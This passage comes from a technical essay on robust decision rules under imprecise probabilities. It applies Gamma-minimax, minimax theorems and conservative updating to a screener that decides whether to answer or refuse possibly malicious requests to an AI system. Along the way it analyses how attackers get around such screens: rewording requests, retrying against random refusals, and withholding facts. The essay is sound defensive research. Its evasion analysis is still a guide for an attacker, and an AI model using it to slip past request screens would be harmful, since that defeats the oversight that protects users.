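and only then. This is Gamma-minimax in terms of gains. If the person is also not indifferent among all acts, the set C is unique. The version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 has the same axioms and theorem.

They weaken independence because the full axiom ignores hedging. If an urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, a bet on either colour could have no chance of winning. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives an even chance whatever the mix. The screener can hedge in a similar way. Refusing every suspicious request has an expected loss of up to 0.996, but answering a random one in 101 of them has an expected loss of 0.990 at every possible share of attackers.

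The theorem gives a conditional defence of Gamma-minimax, because anyone who accepts the axioms must act as the rule prescribes for some set C of distributions. The theorem does not require C to contain every distribution the evidence allows. C is derived from the person's choices, so a bold screener and a cautious one could have the same data and satisfy the same axioms but use different sets.

### Refusing two good bets

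Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that no rule for acting on a set of probabilities is acceptable. In his example, bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 otherwise, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise. Someone who knows about both bets in advance is offered A and then immediately B. Taking both gains $5 whether or not it rains, so refusing both is a mistake.

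Suppose a person is offered two bets on rain. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. A person with a single probability of rain will always take at least one of them. If the probability is instead an interval from 10% to 80%, E-admissibility and maximality make each bet optional, so the person may refuse both.

Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. One is to evaluate bets at the midpoint of the interval, but if the evidence is too thin to fix an exact probability, it is odd for it to fix exact betting odds. The same objection applies to minimax regret, which for two acts is a midpoint rule. Another repair is to say that refusing A narrows the interval, which makes B look attractive, but the person would then be changing an opinion about rain without learning anything about rain. Two others are to require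 people to follow a plan and to judge the two choices as one sequence. Elga replies that B has the same payoffs whether or not A came before it, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

The argument does not refute gamma-minimax, because a rule of this kind forbids refusing both bets. Chandler made this point in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (2014), Sahlin and Weirich made it independently, and Elga accepts it in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A person who follows the rule and looks ahead sees that if she takes A, she will also take B, because together they guarantee $5, while A alone could have a negative expected value. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too and gain nothing. She therefore takes both.

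According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele defend the permissive rules differently, holding that a rule may legitimately permit refusing both bets. They add that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong.

This problem can arise in screening, but it has a practical solution. Suppose the share of attackers could be as high as 20%. E-admissibility would then permit either answering or refusing a request, whether its wording is suspicious or plain. A system that applied the rule to one request at a time could therefore answer suspicious requests and refuse plain ones. That policy is worse than the reverse at every share in the range. At a share of one in 1,000, for example, it loses 1.06 per request, compared with 0.026 for the reverse.

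Applying the rule to whole policies solves this problem, much as Vicig and Seidenfeld recommended comparing whole bundles of tickets. The perverse policy is not best for any share of attackers, so E-admissibility excludes it. Elga's objection to plans is weaker here than in his example, because a developer chooses the policy once and the software then carries it out.

### Pessimism and the edges of the set

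A rule based only on the worst expected loss can be too cautious. In the example, refusing a suspicious request adds only 0.60 to the screener's loss if one request in 10,000 is malicious, and it avoids an extra loss of 28.1 if the share is one in 100. Excessive caution is a more serious concern when the upper limit on the malicious share is one in 3,300. Gamma-minimax still favours refusal there, although refusing could reduce the loss by at most 0.21 and could increase it by 0.60. A screener who takes false refusals seriously has a good reason to prefer minimax regret in such cases.

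Much of the pessimism comes from the set of priors rather than the rule. As Qiu and Luedtke note, Gamma-minimax equals the Bayes rule when the set contains a single prior and the minimax rule when it contains every prior. A single prior of one in 1,000 therefore gives the Bayes policy of the running example. If the share could be anything from none to all, answering could lose 100 after suspicious wording or 30 after plain wording, while refusing loses at most 1, so the screener refuses everyone.

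Between these extremes, the upper limit on the share determines the result. With the lower limit kept at one in 10,000, the Gamma-minimax choices are:

| Upper limit on the share of attackers | Suspicious wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1 in 4,000 | Answer | Answer |
| From about 1 in 4,000 to about 14% | Refuse | Answer |
| Above about 14% | Refuse | Refuse |

The decision depends on the choice of set, much as a Bayesian's decision depends on the choice of prior, and critics can question how the set's limits were chosen. Evidence too thin to support a share of exactly one in 1,000 hardly supports an upper limit of exactly one in 100.

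One way to set the boundaries of the set is to derive them from constraints that someone can defend separately. Qiu and Luedtke define their sets by a list of bounds on expected values. A screener could bound the average share of attackers, or the probability that the share exceeds some level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another method, from Gärdenfors and Sahlin, who rate each distribution by its reliability and discard those below a threshold. Stronger evidence can then shrink the set, but choosing the threshold requires judgement.

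A better reply, in some cases, is that the exact limit does not affect the decision. In the example, the upper limit of one in 100 could be 14 times higher or 40 times lower without changing the policy. A screener can check this before arguing about the right limit. If the policy does change within the plausible range, the arbitrary choice of limit is a real problem, though a single prior has the same problem in a less visible form.

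Making the set very wide to be safe can also prevent learning from data. If the prior probability of harm can be anything from 0 to 1 inclusive, the posterior also runs from 0 to 1 after any evidence, because a prior of 0 stays at 0, a prior of 1 stays at 1, and the priors in between cover the values between. Walley accepted this as a consequence of modelling complete ignorance, and observed that slightly narrower sets can still lead to reasonable conclusions. A screener who wants to learn from data must therefore rule out some priors beforehand.

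### What more evidence is worth

A screener who cannot narrow the set of probabilities by argument might seek more evidence, and the value of that evidence depends on the decision rule. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines the value of information under a rule as the best score the rule allows when the act can depend on the information, minus the best score when it cannot.

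In the running example, suppose a suspicious request has arrived and two kinds of evidence are available. An audit would reveal the exact share of attackers, and a perfect reviewer would reveal whether this request is malicious. The table gives the value of each under three rules, in units of one false refusal. The Bayesian in the first row considers the two ends of the range equally likely after seeing the request's wording. Regret is the shortfall from the best choice possible with the same information.

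| Rule | Audit of the attacker share | Perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, equal weight on the two ends | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Gamma-minimax | 0.006 | 0.996 |
| Minimax regret | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under Gamma-minimax the audit is almost worthless, because it might reveal a share of about one in 4,000. At that share, answering and refusing both lose 0.990, barely less than the 0.996 the screener can guarantee without the audit. Under minimax regret the audit is worth as much as the reviewer, because either one removes all the regret. E-admissibility and maximality give no single value until the screener adds a tie-breaking rule.

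Iskandar distinguishes this value from the ordinary values calculated for each prior in the set. For the perfect reviewer, the ordinary values range from 0.40 to 0.990, so the Gamma-minimax value of 0.996 is above the whole range. If using the reviewer added 0.993 to the loss, the screener would use it under Gamma-minimax but not under any single prior in the set. Iskandar proves that such cases exist and gives one in which the value is 2 under Gamma-minimax and at most 1 under any single prior. The gap disappears if the decision-maker may randomise. Here, answering one suspicious request in 101 guarantees a loss of 0.990 without the reviewer.

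The value of information under Gamma-minimax can fall inside the range of values given by the individual priors. Iskandar's main application compares two ways of managing the side effects of chemotherapy, using a set of priors built from 12 combinations of evidence sources and all mixtures of them. Perfect information is worth £329 per patient under the reference prior, between £84 and £514 across the set, and about £189 under Gamma-minimax. A funder using the reference prior would therefore approve research that provided this information for £250 per patient, while one using Gamma-minimax would reject it.

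Elga notes that Gamma-minimax sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information, which never happens to a Bayesian who maximises expected utility. One cause is dilation, in which a probability interval widens whatever the person observes. Iskandar proves that free information never has a negative value under Gamma-minimax if the decision-maker chooses a complete policy in advance and that policy may ignore the information. This guarantee covers a screener who decides beforehand how to respond to every possible audit result, but not one who waits for the result, updates every prior in the set and then applies the rule afresh.

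## Equilibrium results for a screener and an adapting attacker

A screener who chooses a policy in advance still has to allow for attackers who learn it and reword their requests. In the running example, the two sides stop adapting to each other and reach an equilibrium only if the screener refuses a random fraction of suspicious requests.

### Solving the running example

Let r be the share of suspicious requests that the screener refuses, and q the share of attackers who use suspicious wording. The screener answers every plain request, because refusing them all would add 0.979 to the loss per request and prevent at most 0.030 of harm. If rewording is free and an attacker gains whatever the answer costs the screener, the expected loss per request is

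0.020r + 0.100q(1 − r) + 0.030(1 − q).

As before, an attacker gains 100(1 − r) on average from suspicious wording and 30 from plain wording, so he is indifferent between them when r is 70%.

The screener is indifferent between refusing and answering suspicious requests when q is at the break-even share found earlier, just under 20%.

At r = 70% and q = 20%, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The screener loses 0.044 per request, of which 0.014 comes from false refusals and 0.030 from harm.

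| Policy | All attackers suspicious | All attackers plain | 80% suspicious, as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.086 |
| Refuse 70% of suspicious requests | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Refuse all suspicious requests | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.026 |

The 70% policy has the same loss in every column, so statisticians would call it an equaliser rule. Attackers gain nothing from knowing the refusal rate, provided they cannot see the random draw for their own request. The 20% can be the share of attackers who always use suspicious wording, so no individual attacker has to randomise.

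At equilibrium, the posterior probability that a suspicious request is malicious is 1/101, which equals the Bayes threshold. In effect, attackers use suspicious wording less and less until it is such weak evidence of malice that refusing and answering are equally good.

Compared with refusing every suspicious request, the 70% policy lowers the loss by 0.006 if all attackers switch to plain wording but raises it by 0.018 if they keep their old wording. A screener who considered only those two possibilities would have to be more than 75% sure of the switch for the 70% policy to have the lower expected loss. Above 75%, however, answering everything would have an even lower expected loss. No single belief about the attackers makes random refusal strictly the best policy, and its only advantage is a lower worst-case loss.

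### The minimax and complete class theorems

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a solution. If one player's loss is the other's gain and both may randomise, then

min over screener's strategies of (max over attackers' strategies of the loss) = max over attackers' strategies of (min over screener's strategies of the loss).

The common number is the value of the game, here 0.044. The equality can fail without randomisation. In the example, the best deterministic policy guarantees a loss of at most 0.050, but if all attackers had to choose the same wording and the screener could see it before choosing its policy, the screener would lose at most 0.030.

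In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald treated statistical decisions as games against nature. His complete class theorem, in its simplest form, covers problems with finitely many states and acts. In these problems, every undominated policy is a Bayes policy for some prior over the states, and every policy that is not Bayes is dominated by some Bayes policy.

A graph of the example shows why. Each policy is a point, with its loss when all attackers use suspicious wording on the horizontal axis and its loss when all use plain wording on the vertical axis. Answering everything is at (0.100, 0.030), and refusing all suspicious requests is at (0.020, 0.050). Mixtures of the two lie on the line between them, and no policy lies below that line. A prior assigns weights to the two axes, and the Bayes policies are the points with the lowest weighted total. With a weight of 20% on suspicious wording,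 every point on the line has the same total. With any other weight, one end of the line has the lowest total.

The theorem implies that if a rule based on a credal set recommends an undominated policy, some single prior permits that policy too. A screener therefore cannot justify using a credal set by claiming that it allows good policies a Bayesian could not choose. But the only prior that permits the 70% policy also permits every other refusal rate.

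### A prior that gives the value but not the policy

The connection between worst-case policies and particular priors is the subject of Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*. Write L(P, a) for the expected loss of act a under distribution P. They define the generalised entropy of P as the smallest expected loss that anyone who knew P could achieve:

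H(P) = min over a of L(P, a).

H measures how hard the decision is under P. When the task is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happens, H is the Shannon entropy. In the running example, H is 0.030 + 0.070q when q is below 20%, because answering everything is then best, and 0.050 − 0.030q when q is above 20%. H peaks at 0.044 when q is 20%, so this value of q gives the least favourable prior, the one under which the best policy loses most.

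A saddle point is a distribution P* in the credal set and an act a*, possibly random, such that

L(P*, a*) ≤ L(P*, a) for every act a, and
L(P, a*) ≤ L(P*, a*) for every P in the set.

Grünwald and Dawid prove that if (P*, a*) is a saddle point, then a* is Bayes against P*, P* has the highest generalised entropy in the set, and a* is the robust Bayes (Gamma-minimax) act. The first saddle-point inequality, L(P*, a*) ≤ L(P*, a) for every act a, means that a* is Bayes against P*, so H(P*) = L(P*, a*). For any other P in the set, H(P) is at most L(P, a*), which by the second inequality is at most L(P*, a*), so no distribution in the set has higher entropy than P*. The worst expected loss of any rival act a is at least L(P*, a), which is at least L(P*, a*), the worst expected loss of a*.

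They also prove that a saddle point exists whenever there are finitely many outcomes and acts, the losses are bounded, the set is closed and convex, and the decision-maker may randomise. The running example meets all these conditions.

The entropy must match the losses. Shannon entropy would be highest if half the attackers used suspicious wording. The Bayes policy against that prior refuses every suspicious request and can lose 0.050.

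The theorem suggests that a screener who prefers to work with one prior can find the distribution with the highest generalised entropy and adopt a Bayes policy against it. In the example, this gives the value of the game but doesn't identify the equilibrium policy. Under the highest-entropy distribution, 20% of attackers use suspicious wording. Answering everything, refusing all suspicious requests, and any mixture of the two then each lose 0.044, so all are Bayes policies. But if attackers adapt, a screener who answers everything could lose 0.100, and one who refuses all suspicious requests could lose 0.050.

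Grünwald and Dawid illustrate the same failure with a coin of unknown bias. When the task is to state a probability of heads and the penalty is the squared error, the least favourable coin is fair. The only Bayes forecast against it is 50%, so the procedure finds the robust forecast. When the task is to call heads or tails, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong call, the least favourable coin is again fair, but every way of calling is Bayes against it. Only calling heads or tails with equal probability keeps the expected loss at 1/2 whatever the bias. They write that finding the maximum-entropy distribution, which here is the fair coin, is "of no help whatsoever" in finding the robust act for this second task.

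A narrower credal set can remove the difficulty. If the screener had good evidence that at least 30% of attackers would keep using suspicious wording, the entropy would be highest at exactly 30%. Refusing every suspicious request is the only Bayes policy at that prior, and its worst loss is 0.041. The screener could then use that one prior and would have no reason to randomise. So the case for going beyond a single prior depends on whether the set includes a distribution at which the acts tie, and an adapting attacker has a reason to move towards that distribution.

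Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should use minimax rules. Their model also assumes that nature's choice does not depend on the decision-maker's act. An attacker can adapt to the policy, and the result carries over only because he gains nothing by doing so under the equaliser rule. Statisticians use a related device, the least favourable pair of distributions, to design tests for contaminated data.

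### Games with many kinds of request

Real screens face far more than two kinds of wording. In spam-detection experiments by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), a classifier that accounted for the adversary's best strategy greatly outperformed one trained in the standard way.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) object that each player in that earlier work adapts only once. In the running example, a screener who adapted only once would end up answering everything and could then lose 0.100.

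Dritsoula and colleagues solve for the equilibrium between a defender and an attacker. In their model, a user is an attacker with probability p. An attacker chooses a set of features v, receives a reward R(v), and loses c_d if the defender flags him. Normal users choose features according to a fixed distribution P_N, and the defender loses c_fa for each false alarm. With n possible sets of features, there are 2ⁿ possible classifiers, since the defender can flag or pass each set.

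The defender provably loses nothing by considering only a set of at most n + 1 classifiers, each of which flags every request whose reward to an attacker reaches some threshold. In most cases the defender must choose the threshold at random. The boundary depends on how much the attacker would gain, whereas ordinary machine learning looks for features that separate past attacks from normal traffic.

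They also derive how often attackers use each set of features that the defender flags sometimes but not always:

share of attackers using v = ((1 − p)/p) × (c_fa/c_d) × P_N(v).

With the example's numbers, the formula gives 999 × (1/100) × 0.02, or 19.98%, as before. The formula implies partial mimicry, in which attackers copy the proportions found in normal traffic, but only among the features that reward them most. Copying normal users completely would make attackers harder to detect but would require too many low-value requests.

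This model assumes that an attacker keeps his reward even when the defender flags him. Dritsoula and colleagues consider that reasonable for fake news and malicious apps, which do damage before anyone removes them, but not for a spam filter, because the user never sees a blocked message. A refused request is like a blocked message, so the assumption fits refusals badly. The formula still works for the example because it depends only on what the defender saves by flagging an attack, which is 100 for a suspicious request.

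Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, drop this assumption and also let the attacker's goals be unknown. Attackers come in several types, and the defender has a prior over the types. Let U_i(v) be what type i gains from v if the defender misses it, and D_i(v) what he loses if the defender catches it. The defender's gains and losses from attacks mirror these. Roussillon and Loiseau show that the defender needs to choose only one number per type, G_i, which is the most that type i can gain on average. The lowest flagging probability that achieves this is

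π(v) = the largest, over all types i, of (U_i(v) − G_i) / (U_i(v) + D_i(v)), or zero if that is negative.

The example has one type of attacker, who gains 100 if the screener answers a suspicious request and loses nothing if it refuses. To limit his expected gain to 30, the screener must refuse (100 − 30)/100, or 70%, of suspicious requests. For plainly worded requests, the formula gives a refusal rate of zero.

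A third kind of wording shows how the random threshold works. Suppose 2% of benign requests are worded in a "mildly suspicious" way, and answering a malicious request worded this way causes a loss of 60. The best policy still limits the expected loss from an attack to 30, so the screener should refuse half of the mildly suspicious requests and 70% of the fully suspicious ones. It can produce both rates with one random draw that gives a 50% chance of refusing both kinds, a 20% chance of refusing only the fully suspicious kind, and a 30% chance of answering everything.

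Uncertainty about attackers' goals can change the best refusal rate. If a plainly worded request yielded an answer worth only 10 to half the attackers, and everything else stayed the same, refusing 90% of suspicious requests would limit these attackers to 10 and the others to 30. The total loss would be 0.038, compared with 0.044 at a refusal rate of 70%. Raising the rate from 70% to 90% is worthwhile only if such attackers make up at least 20% of the total. Equilibrium reasoning removes the need for a prior over wording, but the screener still needs one over attackers' goals, much as in adversarial risk analysis.

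Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate their method with 284,807 real card transactions, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replaced the actual frauds with an idealised attacker who gains the amount of the transaction if the bank misses it and nothing otherwise. When blocking a legitimate payment cost the bank 0.6% of its amount, the optimal policy flagged €700 payments about 90% of the time. When it cost 7.4%, the policy flagged them about 10% of the time. The optimal policy therefore depends strongly on the cost of a false alarm. These results are not evidence about real fraudsters, because the attacker in the experiment behaves as the theory assumes.

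### When a deterministic policy is good enough

Researchers who study image classifiers disagree about how much randomisation helps against an attacker who makes small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that their version of this game has no Nash equilibrium when both sides are deterministic, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one performs better.

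Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the attacker randomise too. The attacker may move each input by up to a fixed distance but cannot change its true label. For a bounded loss that satisfies a continuity condition, they prove that the lowest loss a randomised classifier can guarantee equals the highest loss an attacker can force without seeing the classifier. This result, called strong duality, extends von Neumann's equality to this infinite game. Under the same conditions, an approximate equilibrium always exists, and an exact one exists under further conditions on the set of classifiers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, later gave an algorithm whose continuous-time version converges to such an equilibrium.

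Meunier and colleagues motivate randomisation with a small example. Half the data points are at 0 and have a negative label. The rest have a positive label and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels only points left of −1/2 as positive, and the other labels only points right of 1/2 as positive. Each misclassifies a quarter of the data without an attacker and all of it with one. Choosing between them by a coin toss keeps the error rate without an attacker at a quarter and cuts the error rate under attack to three quarters.

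However, a classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong on only half the data, whether or not there is an attack. Under attack, it does better than either of the example's two classifiers and the mixture of them. Randomisation helped because the example allowed only those two.

This result extends beyond the example. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) restates a minimax theorem from earlier work for problems with two labels. If the defender may use any classifier, within very mild mathematical limits, a deterministic one achieves the value of the game.

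This theorem does not contradict the 70% policy, because it assumes that the attacker loses nothing by disguising an input. He can move the input anywhere within the permitted distance, and a mistake harms the defender equally wherever it ends up. In the running example, an attacker who switches to plain wording loses 70 of his 100 units. If plain answers were also worth 100, every attacker would use plain wording, refusing suspicious requests would only add false refusals, and the best policy would be to answer everything. Pinot and colleagues likewise assume a penalty for changing inputs, which helps to explain why they find a need for randomisation. A screener should therefore consider random refusal only where there is evidence that disguise makes an answer less useful to attackers.

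Gains in experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, differ widely. Pinot and colleagues report 55% accuracy under a strong adaptive attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training, the usual defence, which trains a model on attacked images. Meunier and colleagues improved on adversarial training by a little more than one percentage point without losing accuracy on unaltered images, but training a mixture of two models took about four times as long. Neither result transfers directly to a screen for requests, because the attackers in these experiments could change each pixel only slightly, while someone writing to an AI system can rewrite the whole request.

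### Errors in the assumed payoffs and traffic

The equilibrium calculation used exact numbers for the attackers' gains, the screener's losses and the benign traffic, but some of these matter much less than others.

The guarantee of 0.044 depends only on the screener's losses, not on what attackers want, because the 70% policy loses the same amount whichever wording they choose. Dritsoula and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, the defender's equilibrium strategy also maximises her minimum payoff.

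Errors about the screener's own losses do matter, because the 70% refusal rate for suspicious requests comes from the ratio of 30 to 100. A screener who overestimated the harm from plain answers would refuse too few of these requests. In the worst case, each ten percentage points below 70% add 0.008 to the loss, while each ten points above it add only 0.002. Refusing less than about 62% of suspicious requests has a higher worst-case loss than refusing them all, so a screener who is unsure of the ratio is safer refusing too often than too rarely.

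Knowing the attackers' aims can still reduce the loss if the screener commits to a policy first, as in a Stackelberg game. Suppose rewording lowers an attacker's payoff by 10, so that plain wording gains him only 20. If the screener announces that it will refuse 79% of suspicious requests, attackers gain 21 from suspicious wording and prefer it. The screener then loses 0.037. At the Nash equilibrium, where neither side observes the other first, it would lose 0.044. The order of play matters here because rewording hurts the attacker without benefiting the screener. In Roussillon and Loiseau's main model, where the two sides' payoffs from an attack are exact opposites, the defender's best strategy is the same whether or not it commits first.

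Benign traffic affects the size of the loss more than it affects which policy is best. The 70% rate stays optimal as long as fewer than about 10% of benign requests look suspicious, which is five times the assumed 2%. Above that, the screener should answer everything. The 70% rate also stays optimal for any share of attackers between about 0.02% and 3.2%. Above 3.2%, the screener should refuse everything, because attackers can use plain wording too. This upper limit was 14% when the attackers' wording was fixed.

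Roussillon and Loiseau show that a defender can also learn the policy without knowing the benign distribution, the share of attackers or the mix of types. Given a labelled sample of past cases, their training method finds an exactly optimal policy with probability approaching one exponentially fast as the sample grows. The sample need not show how attackers will behave in future, because the model predicts that from their payoffs.

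They also give a method for learning while the system runs. Its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed policy by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions, so the average excess per decision shrinks towards zero. The defender must find out after each decision whether the user was an attacker and, if so, of what type. A bank usually hears about a fraudulent payment from its customer, but a screener of AI requests often gets no such report.

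### What repeated attempts do to random refusal

The most serious weakness of the 70% policy is that attackers can try again. Dritsoula and colleagues model a single encounter and leave explicit treatment of repeated attempts to later work. If a screen makes a fresh random draw for every request, it refuses the same suspicious request n times in a row with probability 0.7ⁿ, and an attacker needs 3.3 attempts on average to get an answer.

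The table below assumes that an attacker loses nothing by making an attempt and stops after getting one answer, and that benign users do not try again. The last two columns give the refusal rate that would bring an attacker's chance of success back down to 30%, and the loss at that rate.

| Attempts | Chance of an answer at a 70% refusal rate | Loss at 70% | Refusal rate needed | Loss at that rate |
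|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.044 | 70% | 0.044 |
| 2 | 51% | 0.065 | 84% | 0.047 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.097 | 93% | 0.049 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.111 | 96% | 0.049 |

With two attempts, the 70% policy is already worse than refusing every suspicious request, which loses at most 0.050. With six or more attempts, it is also worse than answering everything, because the screener suffers almost all the harm in addition to the losses from false refusals. Raising the refusal rate restores the protection but removes most of the advantage of randomising. With ten attempts, the best random policy improves on always refusing suspicious requests by less than 0.001.

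Tests of a random screen should therefore state how many attempts the attacker had. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) includes this number in its definition of security. The attacker submits N samples to the classifier, and a defence counts as effective if it greatly reduces his success rate for the same N or forces him to distort the samples much more to keep the same rate.

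The screener could instead fix the random draws in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) does this for classifiers that add random noise to their inputs, so the same input always gets the same label. The paper proves that a classifier with enough fixed draws is very likely to perform about as well under attack as the randomized original. For refusals, the screener could similarly make one secret draw per request and reuse it whenever the request is repeated.

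That stops exact repetition, but an attacker who changes a few words may get a new draw. The screener would have to attach the draw to something harder to change, such as the subject of the request. But about 30% of subjects would then always get an answer, and once attackers had shared which ones, the screen would be deterministic in practice.

The screener could avoid randomizing by giving partial answers. If it could reply to every suspicious request with something that had 30% of the harm and 30% of the value of a full answer, its losses would match those of the 70% policy. An attacker would gain nothing by asking again unless he could combine several partial answers into a full one. Whether such partial answers exist depends on the subject.

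A screener could also penalize users for each refusal, for example by suspending their accounts. An attacker who can keep trying expects 2.3 refusals before his first answer. That answer gains him 100, while plain wording gains him 30, so he will prefer plain wording once the penalty for each refusal exceeds 30. But at the equilibrium, 100 of every 101 suspicious requests are benign, so nearly all the suspensions would fall on people who meant no harm.

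## Updating on a message that an opponent selected

Users choose which facts to mention as well as how to word them. A screener who overlooks that selection can reach the wrong posterior even when every statement in the message is true. A game-show puzzle illustrates the problem.

### The Monty Hall puzzle

A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is and always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat. He opens door 3 and asks whether the contestant wants to switch to door 2.

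It is tempting to reason that door 3 is out and the other two were equally likely, so each now has a probability of 1/2. That ignores how the host chose. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others. Let h be the probability that he then opens door 3. By Bayes' theorem,

P(car behind door 1 | host opens door 3) = (1/3 × h) / (1/3 × h + 1/3) = h / (1 + h).

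| How door 3 came to be open | Probability that the car is behind door 1 |
|---|---|
| The host opens door 3 only when he has to | 0 |
| The host tosses a coin when he has a choice | 1/3 |
| The host opens door 3 whenever he can | 1/2 |
| Someone who doesn't know where the car is opens door 2 or 3 at random and happens to find a goat behind door 3 | 1/2 |

The contestant sees the same goat in every case. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, trace the mistake to conditioning in a "naive space", which lists only the places where the car might be. A "sophisticated space" also lists what the host would do in each case. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer, but only if the contestant knows h.

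### When ordinary conditioning is safe

Statisticians call a message a coarsening of the truth if it reveals only that the truth lies in some set of possibilities. Ordinary conditioning on that set is correct under a condition called coarsening at random:

P(message | x) = P(message | y) for all possibilities x and y that the message leaves open.

Eliminating the possibilities that a message rules out and rescaling the rest gives the right probabilities only if the message was equally likely under each remaining possibility. Monty Hall cannot meet this condition for both of the doors he might open. If the contestant picks door 1, he always opens door 3 when the car is behind door 2, so he would also have to open door 3 whenever the car is behind door 1. But then he would open door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, and a contestant who saw door 2 open would be wrong to give door 1 a probability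 of 1/2.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is certain to hold only if no two possible messages overlap. If messages overlap, it holds only in special cases, such as when a question is picked at random, without regard to the truth, and the message is the true answer (as in the last row of the table). A screener can therefore safely condition on the true answer to a question it picked at random, provided the user has to answer, but not on a fact the user volunteered.

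An attacker violates coarsening at random because he knows the truth and decides what to reveal based on it. Zaffalon and Miranda (2014), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, note that selective reporting in general is incompatible with this condition.

In the running example, suppose some requests reach the screener without the passage it needs to classify their wording as suspicious or plain. If passages go missing at random, the posterior for such a request equals the prior of 0.1%, which is below both Bayes thresholds, so the screener should answer. If only suspiciously worded requests lose the passage, the posterior is 3.85% and the screener should refuse.

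The screener cannot tell from the incomplete messages alone whether they were coarsened at random. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that any pattern of observed messages is compatible with that condition. To test it, the screener would have to recover the missing passages for a sample of requests.

These results also assume that messages are true. A false claim about who the user is rules nothing out, so the screener should condition on the user having made the claim. This requires knowing how often malicious and benign users make that claim.

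### Considering every way to fill the gap

De Cooman and Zaffalon (2004), in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, propose a rule for someone who knows nothing about how information goes missing. Let o be the incomplete message and x a full wording that could lie behind it. Whatever process removes the passage, Bayes' theorem gives

P(malicious | o) = Σ w(x) P(malicious | x), with w(x) proportional to P(x) P(o | x).

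The posterior is thus a weighted average of the posteriors for the full wordings. If nothing is known about the process, P(o | x) could be anything from 0 to 1 for each wording, so all the weight could fall on any one of them. The extremes are therefore

lower probability of malice = min over x of P(malicious | x),
upper probability of malice = max over x of P(malicious | x).

This is the conservative updating rule, which also applies to expected values and to imprecise priors. For a request with a missing passage, it gives an interval from 0.02% to 3.85%. Refusing is better at one end and answering at the other, so maximality permits both. The Gamma-minimax rule favours refusal.

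The derivation depends on an assumption that attackers can easily break. It uses P(malicious | x) where Bayes' theorem strictly requires P(malicious | x, o). De Cooman and Zaffalon state this as an irrelevance assumption, meaning that once the full wording is known, learning that part of it was missing doesn't change the probability of malice. That is reasonable if passages go missing because of what they contain, but false if malicious users remove them on purpose and benign users lose them by accident. If every malicious request lacks the passage and 1% of benign ones do, then among a million requests, 1,000 of the 10,990 incomplete ones are malicious. The posterior is 9.1%, far outside the supposedly conservative interval.

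Without the irrelevance assumption, and with no other information about the process, the interval for the posterior runs from 0 to 1. The screener can narrow it by studying benign requests. If at least 1% of them lose the passage, the posterior cannot exceed 9.1%, whatever attackers do.

Treating every gap as suspect is unnecessary when some information goes missing at random. Zaffalon and Miranda's conservative inference rule uses ordinary conditioning for such information. For information that someone may have chosen to withhold, it takes the lowest and highest values over all the ways to fill the gap. A screener could use ordinary conditioning for account records lost in a server fault and the range of values for details the user omitted.

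Zaffalon and Miranda illustrate the rule with an artificial medical model. A patient is short of breath, and a junior doctor's notes establish only that he smokes or has recently been to Asia, but not both. The senior doctor suspects that the patient withheld the rest for private reasons.

| What the doctor assumes | Probability of cancer | Probability of tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has been to Asia | 5.2% | 25.8% |
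| The patient smokes | 42.3% | 4.2% |
| The answer is missing at random | 41.8% | 4.5% |

Under the conservative rule, the doctor cannot rank the two diseases and asks the patient, who turns out to have been to Asia. After an abnormal X-ray, the probability of tuberculosis is 75.4%. A doctor who assumed that the answer was missing at random might have gone straight to the X-ray and then put the probability of cancer at 85.9%. The choice of patient favors the cautious rule, since only 1% of people in the model have been to Asia and half smoke. For most patients with the same notes, assuming random missingness would have favored the correct disease. The example better supports a narrower lesson, that the doctor should ask when asking takes little effort.

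The rule assumes that the two processes act on separate parts of the evidence and do not interact. The screener also has to decide which gaps are random, and Zaffalon and Miranda warn that it is usually impossible to tell from the data.

### When evidence widens the interval

Even a complete observation can be harmful if the screener does not know what it indicates. Suppose that 0.8% of requests are malicious, that answering a malicious request causes a loss of 100, and that refusing a harmless one still causes a loss of 1. Every request also carries a marker, such as a formatting feature, which is A for half of all requests and B for the other half. The screener knows nothing about how the marker relates to malice.

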